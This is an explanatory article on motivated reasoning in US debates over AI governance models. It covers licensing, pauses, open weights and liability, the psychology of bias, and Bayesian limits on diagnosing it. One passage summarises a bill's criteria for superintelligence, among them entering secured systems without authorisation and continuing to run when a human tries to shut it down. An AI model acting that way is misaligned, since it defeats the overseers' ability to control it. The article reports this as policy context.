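# Motivated reasoning in advocacy for AI governance models

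## The rival models of AI governance and the charge of motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a conclusion affects, usually without their noticing, how they seek, weigh or remember evidence. Psychologists have studied it in smokers who play down the evidence that tobacco is harmful and in voters who judge a study by whether it favours their party. The term has also become an accusation in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI). People who argue over how society should control AI often favour the arrangement that suits what they already valued, worked for or owned, and their opponents see this as a reason for distrust.

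A governance model is a proposal for who decides how companies build and release AI, under what rules, and with what power to enforce them. A commitment is a value, loyalty, career, public stance or financial stake that a person had before judging a policy. Five commitments come up often in this dispute: economic liberty, national advantage, the commercial position of a particular firm, fairness and the repair of harms that AI already causes, and reducing the risk that advanced AI wipes out humanity.

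The choice between models is open in the United States. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Republicans still hold the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for several kinds of AI law but considers the scope and timing of any statute uncertain.

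### Six models on offer in December 2026

| Model | Who can stop a release | Typical defenders | Commitments it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company safety frameworks | The company | AI developers, the Trump administration | Commercial position, national advantage |
| Disclosure and audit laws | The company, under outside scrutiny | State legislators, market-minded policy institutes, privacy groups | Economic liberty, present harms |
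| Licensing or a power to block | A regulator or a court | Safety advocates, some leading developers | Extinction risk, commercial position of firms that can comply |
| Coordinated slowdown or pause | Governments, or companies acting together | Safety campaigners, some AI company staff, legislators on the left | Extinction risk, fairness |
| Open-weight release with little prior restraint | Nobody, once the model is public | Open-model developers, start-ups, academic researchers | Economic liberty, commercial position, national advantage |
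| Liability after harm | The company, which pays if harm follows | Consumer advocates, legislators of both parties | Present harms, economic liberty |

In a voluntary safety framework, a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Governments often add pledges to these frameworks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give federal agencies access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), the scheme does not authorise any mandatory licence. President Trump's stated reasons are economic liberty and national advantage. He says that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and that the country must keep its "global AI dominance".

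In the newest pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, ten AI companies joined several governments. The companies included OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text, but he told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

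Disclosure and audit laws turn some of these promises into duties but still let companies decide whether to release their systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This model also has the best legislative record. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones stalled while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. This may be because legislators learned what was workable or because industry limited what could pass.

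Supporters of disclosure disagree about which level of government should require it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel in Washington where Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for one consistent national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Both accepted that AI needs more oversight.

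Strict licensing requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. A weaker version lets the developer go ahead unless a regulator or judge intervenes. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an essay in Common Dreams, argues for the strict version. Its argument is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe, so the law has to act beforehand.

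Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out options closer to the weaker version. An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use, for example after an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The draft bill Anthropic took to Congress in October is narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. OpenAI's proposal contains no such power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot stop a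 deployment.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. It therefore belongs in two rows of the table.

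The US government has already blocked AI models without a licensing statute. In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes this as de facto licensing in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. Anthropic cut off access to two models on June 12 because of export controls and restored it on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, applies the same label to a later White House framework that the administration had not published. The administration had thus come close to licensing models, though it had disclaimed licensing on paper. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *We’re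 Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that no specific statute limits these powers, so officials could use them against a company whose models they consider "too woke".

A slowdown or pause would limit the pace of AI development as a whole. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Defenders of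 a pause usually argue from extinction risk, but a legislator concerned mainly about workers or the power of large companies can support the same bill for those reasons.

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Mistral has built much of its reputation on releasing such models. Defenders argue that open weights let outsiders inspect a model, let small firms build without a large company's permission, and prevent a few organisations from controlling AI. Some add that a country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its models. Executive Order 14409 still allows for open release, since section 3(c) disclaims any permit requirement for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Open release is hard to reconcile with a power to block models,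 because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies. Anyone who relies on the later remedies in Anthropic's framework therefore has a reason to worry about open weights.

Under a liability model, developers are free to release AI systems but must pay for the harm those systems cause. Two current bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the CLAIM Act of Representative Lori Trahan, would let victims of hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) sue the operators and developers. Liability appeals to people who care most about present harms, because victims receive money, and to some defenders of economic liberty, because nobody has to ask permission. It also combines easily with other models. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants liability rules alongside incident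 reporting and a government power to halt dangerous models, and Anthropic's framework would not grant companies immunity merely for obeying federal rules.

People tend to favor the governance model that matches their commitments, but there are many exceptions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who once worked in sales at Google, wrote a disclosure bill that the Republican White House condemned as "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. People with similar worries can also favor different remedies. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares *Pacing the Frontier* with three other open letters of 2026, one on human rights and two on independent evaluation. All four respond to the speed of AI progress and call for independent oversight, but their priorities differ and few people signed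 more than one. The human rights letter, whose 84 signatories come mainly from outside the rich Western countries, stresses the inequities that the AI race makes worse.

### What the charge claims

The charge of motivated reasoning is that an advocate's commitment, and not only the evidence, explains why they find the case for a governance model convincing. This causal claim implies that the case would have persuaded the same person less if they had met the same evidence with a different commitment. The charge can hold even if the evidence had much more influence than the commitment, and it leaves open whether the advocate's conclusion is true.

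Accusers seldom state the charge this carefully. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, for instance, critics link the companies' warnings to their upcoming share sales, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismisses calls for a slowdown as the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Such remarks can mean that a person is lying, has money at stake, belongs to a certain social circle or has fooled themselves. Each of these accusations needs different evidence.

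### An engineer who turns against licensing

A hypothetical engineer supports licensing while she works at a university. She then joins a company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, and takes part of her pay in shares. Eighteen months later, she argues publicly that licensing would be a mistake. Her reasons are respectable: safety tests are immature, regulators are slow, and licensing invites regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public.

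The engineer may have changed her view because she learned something. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist, and Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing the safety of AI systems. If she had assumed otherwise before seeing the tests from the inside, she has good reason to think less of a licence that depends on them.

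If an advocate's reasoning is motivated, she judges evidence by uneven standards. She readily accepts a memo about a botched government review, but when a memo describes a review that caught a dangerous flaw, she looks for mistakes in its method. She does not notice the difference and would sincerely deny it. She cannot believe whatever she likes, because she needs a case that looks reasonable to her, but the real weakness of current tests gives her one. Her argument may then be identical to that of a colleague who reached it honestly.

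Strategic advocacy means knowingly presenting a one-sided case, whatever the advocate privately believes. On this account, the engineer may still think licensing is wise but speak against it because her employer wants allies before a hearing. Lawyers and lobbyists do this openly as part of their work. It involves no self-deception, whereas a motivated reasoner believes what she says.

An AI company employee who owns shares in the company has a conflict of interest if she gains from one answer, whether or not the gain affects her judgement. If a licence would delay the company's next model, her shares would probably lose value. This was true on her first day, before she had formed any view. Rules about conflicts of interest can therefore work without anyone having to determine how she reasoned. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to certify their independence, which may include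 disclosing shares, board seats and employment, and it suggests a waiting period between jobs. Anthropic's draft bill would let AI developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

Selection effects link jobs to opinions because people with certain opinions choose certain jobs, or employers choose them. Selection alone cannot explain the engineer, who supported licensing when she arrived, but it could explain part of her story if she already had private doubts that drew her to the company. It better explains the pattern an outsider sees across a whole workforce. If supporters of strict rules tend to resign, the people who stay will look as though the job changed their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, and the engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a call for a pause. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*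 show that many people who share some of those concerns stay.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and to trust, evidence that agrees with what one already believes, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. Suppose one clumsy official review in her first month leaves the engineer with a tentative view that licensing fails. From then on she notices failures and forgets successes. She would do the same if she owned no shares, and she would do it even for a belief she hated, such as that her own speciality will soon be obsolete. Motivated reasoning can use the same habits of search and memory, but the desire for the conclusion drives them.

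She might also disagree with her former colleagues only about values. Both sides could expect licensing to prevent some serious accidents and delay some new medicines by a year, but she now gives the delay more weight. *What Do We Want From AI?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that nobody objects to fairness as a general idea, but that people clash fiercely over which particular arrangements are fair, and that pursuing liberty can come at the expense of equality. Neither side has to be mistaken for such a dispute to arise. The dispute becomes harder to judge if her values changed after she took the job, because there may be no fact that could show the new weighting to be wrong.

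Several of these explanations can hold at once, and all of them apply equally to people on other sides. Another engineer might leave the company for a nonprofit whose donors fear human extinction and come to support licensing there. A founder whose start-up runs on free open-weight models has a stake in open release. A scholar who made her name by documenting biased algorithms has a stake in the claim that present harms deserve priority, and an analyst who has spent twenty years opposing occupational licences has a stake in the claim that AI licences will fail too.

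### Where a wish can enter the calculation

Probability theory offers a standard for how far a piece of evidence should change a person's mind, which helps to locate the damage that a motive could do. The standard is Bayes' rule, and its odds form is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of two thirds means odds of 2 to 1. The prior odds are a person's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are their odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

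Suppose the engineer starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the claim that licensing would prevent serious accidents. She then sees government testers miss a dangerous flaw in a trial review. She puts the chance of such a miss at 20% if licensing would work and 80% if it would not, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. Her posterior odds are 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, or 1 to 2, and her probability falls from 67% to 33%. A former colleague who started at 8 to 1 and accepts the same ratio ends at 2 to 1, still in favour. Neither has made a mistake. They disagree because they started with different odds, which may reflect different experience.

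The formula has no term for what the engineer would like to be true, so her wishes can bias the result only by distorting her inputs. If a fair estimate of the chance of a miss under a working licence were 40%, the ratio would be 1/2 and she should finish at even odds, so her ratio of 1/4 lowers her odds too much. She might also weigh each report fairly but search only for reports of failed reviews, and forget to allow for that selection. Once the formula has given her a probability that licensing prevents accidents, she must still use her values to decide how much delay or lost freedom that protection is worth.

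The critic who suspects her can apply the rule to his own suspicion. He has seen her join an AI company and then turn against licensing. Motivated reasoning would make that change of position likely, but so would learning something real about the state of safety testing, or a request from her employer for public support. Unless he has reason to think that one of these leads to such a change much more often than the others, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and the change by itself should barely affect his odds.

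## How motivated reasoning works and why it is hard to tell from honest updating

A critic who suspects the engineer of motivated reasoning needs to find an effect that wishes have on reasoning but learning does not. Psychologists have looked for such effects since the 1950s. They now have a widely used account of how wishes influence reasoning, but still disagree about how to show that a wish influenced a particular judgement.

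### Kunda's account

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals work through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person brings to a question.

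Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock did this by telling people that they would have to justify their judgements to others. In a simulated murder trial, these people relied less on whichever evidence they had seen first. The warning had no effect when it came after the evidence but before the judgement, which suggests that it changed how people took in the evidence and did not merely make their answers more cautious. Accuracy goals fail when people know no better method, and Tetlock and Boettger found that the same pressure led people to make less extreme predictions when given irrelevant details.

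Directional goals can shift beliefs only so far. Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept it only if they succeed. In an experiment by Linder, Cooper and Jones, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, presumably because they wanted to see their behaviour as sensible. They still opposed the law, though, because their earlier beliefs limited how far they could move.

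People build a case for what they want to believe partly by searching their memories. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. Those who wanted to be introverts recalled more times when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. The speed matters because people can choose which memories to report but have less control over how quickly a memory comes to them. The search feels objective because people do not notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories.

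Kunda also raised the possibility that wanting a conclusion affects only which question people ask themselves. An engineer who would like licensing to be a mistake asks herself whether licensing fails, then looks for cases where it does, because people test most ideas by looking for cases that fit. A study by Lord, Lepper and Preston supports this view. Participants who were told to be objective still judged unwelcome research more harshly, but the bias disappeared when participants had to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result. An advocate who sincerely tries to be fair may therefore remain biased, so her sincerity is poor evidence of whether she is.

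*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still uses Kunda's distinction between the two goals but treats the conditions that trigger motivated reasoning as an open question. Kunda's theory explains how shares in an AI company could bias an engineer but does not predict whether they will.

### Where a wish can act, and how strongly

Wanting a conclusion to be true can affect which evidence a person chooses, how she judges it, when she stops looking and what she remembers. Researchers have measured these effects separately, mostly with students or online volunteers and mostly on political topics.

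The largest measured effect is on which evidence people choose to read. In a typical experiment, participants see a list of article titles and pick some to read. Hart and colleagues combined such experiments in a 2009 meta-analysis, *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, and found that the odds of choosing material that agreed with the participant's view were 1.92 times the odds of choosing material that disagreed. A founder who releases open-weight models and reads about two articles in favour of open release for every one against would be about as selective as the average participant.

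Researchers study how people judge evidence by showing them arguments or studies that differ only in which side they support. In a 2019 meta-analysis of partisan bias in the United States, Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants. People rated the same information as better when it suited their politics. The average correlation was about 0.25, which corresponds to a difference in ratings of roughly half a standard deviation. On a seven-point scale of quality, that might be the difference between a 3.5 and a 4. Liberals and conservatives showed almost the same bias, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255 respectively.

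In the experiments reported in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked undergraduates to set their feelings aside and evaluate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They timed the students and asked them to write down their thoughts. Students with strong views and good political knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to attack them. They wrote six or more critical thoughts about opposing arguments, but an average of about half a critical thought about arguments on their own side. Students with weaker views and less knowledge were more even-handed, but still had about three times as many thoughts that favoured their own side as thoughts that opposed it.

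The timings show that the most biased students thought hardest and directed their effort at one side, so bias need not come from laziness. A policy expert reading an opponent's report could plausibly do the same, but Taber and Lodge studied undergraduates. Experiments on paid experts and debaters offer a closer comparison.

What people want to believe can also determine when they stop looking for evidence. Someone who checks an unwelcome result three times and a welcome one once can do every check correctly and still end up with a biased set of results. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan demonstrated this with a logic puzzle in which participants chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Solving it requires looking for a counterexample, which only about 15% of participants normally did. When the rule implied that they might die early, about half did. Most of those who could look for a counterexample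 did so only when they disliked the rule.

Motivated reasoning has its weakest effect on memory. In some experiments people remember arguments they agree with about 10% better, in others there is no difference, and sometimes they remember the opposing arguments better. Recalling an opponent's argument does not guarantee fairness, because people may remember the most irritating version instead of the best one.

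Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a well-known effect they called motivated numeracy, in which people who were good with numbers were more likely than others to misread data on gun control in line with their politics. Later studies did not reproduce it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's beliefs after receiving political information with the beliefs implied by Bayes' rule, and measured analytic thinking with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In contrast to Kahan's result, more analytic people ended up closer to the beliefs implied by Bayes' rule. Most studies find that knowledge of a subject, which is distinct from analytic thinking, neither increases nor removes the bias.

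The backfire effect is the claim that correcting a falsehood makes people believe it more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler observed it in 2010 among conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on dozens of other topics and almost never found it. People usually shift their beliefs towards the evidence, though perhaps less than they should. An AI executive or safety campaigner whose beliefs do not shift at all is therefore unusual, and the general psychology of bias does not fully explain their behaviour.

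### Whether small biases compound

An error of half a point on a seven-point scale could help produce the disagreements in AI policy if it compounds. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive bias before working on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argues that small errors grow because each stage of reasoning feeds the next. A person who reads too much from one side, rates its arguments too generously and then remembers them too well has made three errors in the same direction. She also trusts experts who have made the same errors and counts their agreement as further evidence.

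Herd thinks the question of AI risk is unusually exposed to this process. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition becomes reliable only where the environment is regular and experts get plenty of practice with quick feedback. Unlike chess players, people who forecast the effects of superintelligence lack those conditions, because nothing yet corrects their mistakes.

He adds that people choose how to frame the problem before they weigh any evidence, and that this choice is influential. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith described six steps that must all occur for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Nate Soares instead listed conditions that must all hold for humanity to avoid one, and put the risk above 90%. To see how much the framing can matter, suppose someone gives each of six steps towards catastrophe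 a probability of 60%, given the steps before it. The chance of catastrophe is then about 5%. If they instead give each of six conditions for safety the same 60%, the chance of safety is about 5% and the chance of catastrophe is 95%. Carlsmith and Soares had detailed reasons for their numbers, so framing may explain only a small part of their disagreement. But a person who never tries the other framing could reach an extreme answer through a series of moderate judgements.

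To estimate the combined effect, Herd expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion. For a typical thinker, he uses 1.9 for the selection of evidence, 1.12 for its evaluation, 1.1 for memory and 1.25 for framing. Four similar factors for social influence bring the product to about 9, which he reduces to 6.6 because the biases will not always push in the same direction. A claim that deserves a probability of 50% would then seem nearly 87% likely. The same method gives almost 70% for a scientist who selects evidence carefully and 58% for someone who works very hard to avoid bias.

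Herd calls these estimates very rough, and some have little connection to data. He found no usable measurements of framing effects, so he guessed, and he assumed that social influence roughly doubles the number of biases at similar strength. The conversion into odds is also doubtful, because a person who rates a study 12% higher does not necessarily treat it as 12% stronger evidence. The figure for selection is even harder to interpret. If each article were strong enough to double the odds, reading six on one side and three on the other would multiply the odds by eight, but a reader who knew that her sample was lopsided could correct for it and have no bias. The result also depends on how Herd discounts for biases that partly cancel. He takes 70% of the increase in the final product. If he took 70% of each factor on a logarithmic scale, which is more natural for quantities that multiply,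 the total would be about 4.7, and the typical thinker would arrive at 82%.

The argument that biases can compound holds without these numbers, but its importance depends on them. Biases compound only if they mostly point the same way and nobody corrects them between stages. Many people in public disputes are eager to correct an opponent, so compounding is probably stronger among allies than between rivals. Herd applies the argument to both optimists and pessimists, and his main conclusion is that nearly everyone in the debate is too confident.

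### How honest reasoners produce the same pattern

Most of the experiments above compare people who want different things. Those people usually also believe different things, which could explain the results even if their wishes had no effect. Critics raised this objection in the 1970s against studies of self-serving judgements. For example, a person who thinks she is good at her job may reasonably doubt a test on which she did badly.

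Honest prior beliefs can have a large effect on how a reader judges a study's method. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that licensing would prevent serious accidents. Before she sees the result of a study of a licensing scheme, she thinks there is a 70% chance that its method is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time. If the study supports licensing, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the method to 78%. If a study with the same method finds against licensing, her confidence in it falls to 55%. An experimenter who compared her two ratings would call her biased, although both follow correctly from her prior beliefs.

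If she is honest, the unwelcome result should lower her confidence in licensing from 80% to 53%, even after she has marked down the study. If she reads one study on each side, the two cancel and she should return to 80%. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with opposite conclusions, and both groups became more extreme. This is harder to explain as honest updating, because honest readers can become more confident after balanced evidence only if they make a further assumption, such as that one research team deserves less trust.

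James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that differences in trust might account for most of the apparent motivated reasoning about climate change. In their model, everyone wants the truth but people disagree about which sources are credible. The published evidence could not separate this model from a directional motive, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion. They concluded that researchers had little clear evidence either way, not that directional motives were rare. The distinction matters because a trusted messenger may persuade someone who rejects a finding out of distrust, but may achieve little if she dislikes the conclusion itself.

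Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand extended the criticism to the standard experimental design in a second 2020 article, *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Experimenters usually assign at random whether a participant sees agreeable or disagreeable information, but they cannot assign the participant's politics, and people with different politics also differ in many other beliefs. Random assignment therefore shows that the information affected the groups differently, but not why.

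How much a warning from an AI company changes someone's mind depends on how far they trust the company. Suppose a company reports that its new model is dangerous. One observer thinks the company would issue such a report with a probability of 0.9 if the model were dangerous and 0.1 if it were not, so her likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Another thinks the probability is 0.9 in both cases, because the warning makes the company's product sound powerful, so his likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If both started with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4, she moves to 9 to 4, which is 69%, and he stays at 20%. They disagree only about how the company behaves, but each may think the other is refusing to face facts.

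Probability theory places some limits on distrust. If the company must issue either a warning or an all-clear, the sceptic has implied that it gives an all-clear with a probability of 0.1 whether or not the model is dangerous. He must therefore ignore an all-clear as well. Likewise, a safety advocate who says that a company's reassurances carry no information must also ignore its warnings. Most people's distrust is less complete, so they can reasonably treat the two messages unequally. If warnings cost a company sales, it might issue one for about 20% of its dangerous models and only 1% of its safe ones. A warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 20, while an all-clear would have a ratio of about 0.8 and barely change anyone's mind.

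Writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan suggested that a person's political outlook determines both her prior and the likelihood ratio she assigns to new information. On this view, an observer may conclude that her existing beliefs make her reject the evidence, when her outlook has produced both the beliefs and the rejection. The two explanations should differ on new subjects. Someone who has never thought about audits of AI companies has no settled belief to protect, but on Kahan's account her politics could still slant her reading of the first study she sees.

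### Little's equivalence result

The political scientist Andrew Little formalized the objection in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. He proved that for any person influenced by a directional motive, one can imagine a person without the motive who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any piece of evidence. He calls this second person a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent."

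A simple case uses the engineer again. Suppose that her honest prior odds in favour of licensing are 2 to 1, but her wish for a different answer cuts the odds she arrives at by half. Testers then miss a dangerous flaw, and this evidence has a fair likelihood ratio of 1/2. Her odds become

2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

A colleague has no such wish, but began with odds of 1 to 1 because of a bad experience with regulators. His odds become 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. Both now give licensing a probability of 33%. If a later report has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of licensing, both move to 3 to 2, or 60%. They will keep agreeing however many reports arrive, because multiplying her odds by the factor for her wish has the same effect as starting from his prior.

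Asking for their beliefs in advance may not reveal the difference. If the wish already affects the engineer's beliefs before she sees any evidence, she will sincerely report odds of 1 to 1, just as her colleague does. If the wish instead distorted how she read each new report, her pattern of updates would be harder to explain by a different prior about licensing alone, but an honest colleague who trusted the reports less could show the same pattern.

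Little concludes that comparing how people with different parties or priors respond to information "has no diagnostic value in detecting motivated reasoning". In Bayesian terms, the responses are equally likely under motivated reasoning and honest updating, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This applies to much of the evidence that people offer in disputes about AI. If AI company staff doubt a report on catastrophic risk and safety campaigners accept it, we cannot tell from this which group, if either, is biased. Nor can a company executive rebut a charge of bias just by describing priors that would justify all of her conclusions. Such priors always exist, so describing them does not show that they are why she holds those conclusions.

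The result also does not make all priors equally reasonable. A prior often comes from earlier reasoning, which a wish may have influenced years before. Herd objects to calling people fully rational when their conclusions depend on which evidence and which friends they happened to come across first. Kunda argued that one motivational process could explain findings in many areas, whereas explaining them by priors meant assuming a separate difference in priors for each experiment, often without evidence that the difference existed. This is a good reason to think that motivated reasoning is common, but a much weaker argument about one engineer, who may really have had the unusual experience that explains her prior.

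### When people agree on the risk and disagree on the rule

Beliefs about facts are only one source of disagreement about policy. Suppose that a rule costs C and removes a share r of a risk. If the bad event has probability p and would cause a loss L, the rule prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth having if this exceeds its cost, which means that

p > C/(rL)

Suppose a rule costs 1 and removes a fifth of the risk (C = 1, r = 0.2). One person thinks a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, perhaps because she counts the lives of future generations, so her threshold is 1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.5%. Another puts the loss at 100, so his threshold is 1/(0.2 × 100) = 5%. Both believe the probability of catastrophe is 2%. The rule therefore prevents an expected loss of 4 by her estimate and 0.4 by his. She supports the rule and he opposes it, although they agree about the probability of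 catastrophe, the cost of the rule and how well it would work.

The same gap can arise from a factual disagreement about the rule. If she came to think that it would remove only 2% of the risk, her threshold would rise to 5% as well, and she would oppose it without being any less worried about AI. An observer therefore cannot infer someone's estimate of the danger from their position on a rule. Campaigners make this mistake when they assume that anyone who opposes licensing doesn't see the risk, as do opponents of regulation who assume that every supporter is a doomer.

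Either person could still be biased, since a wish could distort any of the formula's four inputs. Disliking the rule might lead someone to exaggerate C or set p too low. But the critic has to say which input is wrong and what a fair value would be.

### Designs that can reveal a motive

Little's result rules out one kind of comparison. Researchers can look for a motive in other ways, each of which holds constant something that varies in ordinary observation.

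Kunda tested for motivated reasoning with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine believed the article less than women who drank little. Prior beliefs could explain that difference, since heavy caffeine users may have always thought it safe. But men who drank a lot of caffeine presumably had similar beliefs about it, and they were no more sceptical than other men. The women's scepticism also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor. The test's weakness is that it assumes men and women who drank equal amounts had the same beliefs, and such an assumption would be much harder to defend in a comparison between AI companies and universities.

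A stronger method is to assign people a motive at random. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola writes that scholars now mostly agree a test needs to manipulate the motive itself, but argues that nobody had yet done it cleanly. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski tried a version of this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Misinformation Judgments* (2026). They gave participants a personality test, then randomly assigned each of them to a team for a particular nation, telling them falsely that their personality matched it. Because assignment was random, the teams had no reason to differ in their prior beliefs. Participants still showed a small but statistically reliable bias towards their own team. A loyalty formed minutes ago is weak compared with loyalty to a career or a cause, so the small effect may understate the bias that stronger loyalties produce.

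Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses a different approach, in which an honest person should not change her mind at all. Thaler asked participants for their median estimate of some quantity, the value they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. He then gave them a message from a source that might be truthful or lying. The message said only that the true value was above, or below, their median. Participants then judged how likely the source was to be truthful.

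Imagine a safety campaigner who estimates that AI companies reported 30 serious incidents to California last year. A message says that the number was higher. By her own estimate, there is a 50% chance that this is true. A truthful source would therefore send the message "higher" with a probability of 1/2. A lying source would send it only if the number was in fact lower, which also has a probability of 1/2. Her likelihood ratio for the source's honesty is

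(1/2) / (1/2) = 1

If the campaigner gave the source a 50% chance of being honest before reading the message, she should still give it 50% afterwards. The same holds for an opponent of regulation who estimated 10 incidents and reads that there were more than 10. If the campaigner comes to trust the source more and the opponent comes to trust it less, their prior beliefs cannot explain the change, because neither message gave them any information about the source's honesty.

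The design deals with both parts of the usual objection. Different beliefs about the quantity do not matter because each person receives a message about her own median, and different levels of trust do not matter because the message should not change them. Thaler's earlier work identified another difficulty, which is that ordinary mistakes in updating can be larger than the effect of a motive and hide it. The design avoids this too, because people who generally react too weakly or too strongly to evidence have nothing to react to. Thaler found politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

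This inference holds only if participants report their real median and understand that the source's honesty is unrelated to the answer. Someone who expects a higher number than she states has a reason to trust a message that the true number is higher. A single change in trust may be random error, so researchers look for a consistent difference between welcome and unwelcome messages. The method works best on quantities that somebody can check. It could test beliefs about incident reports or compliance costs, but it could not directly test beliefs about the probability of human extinction.

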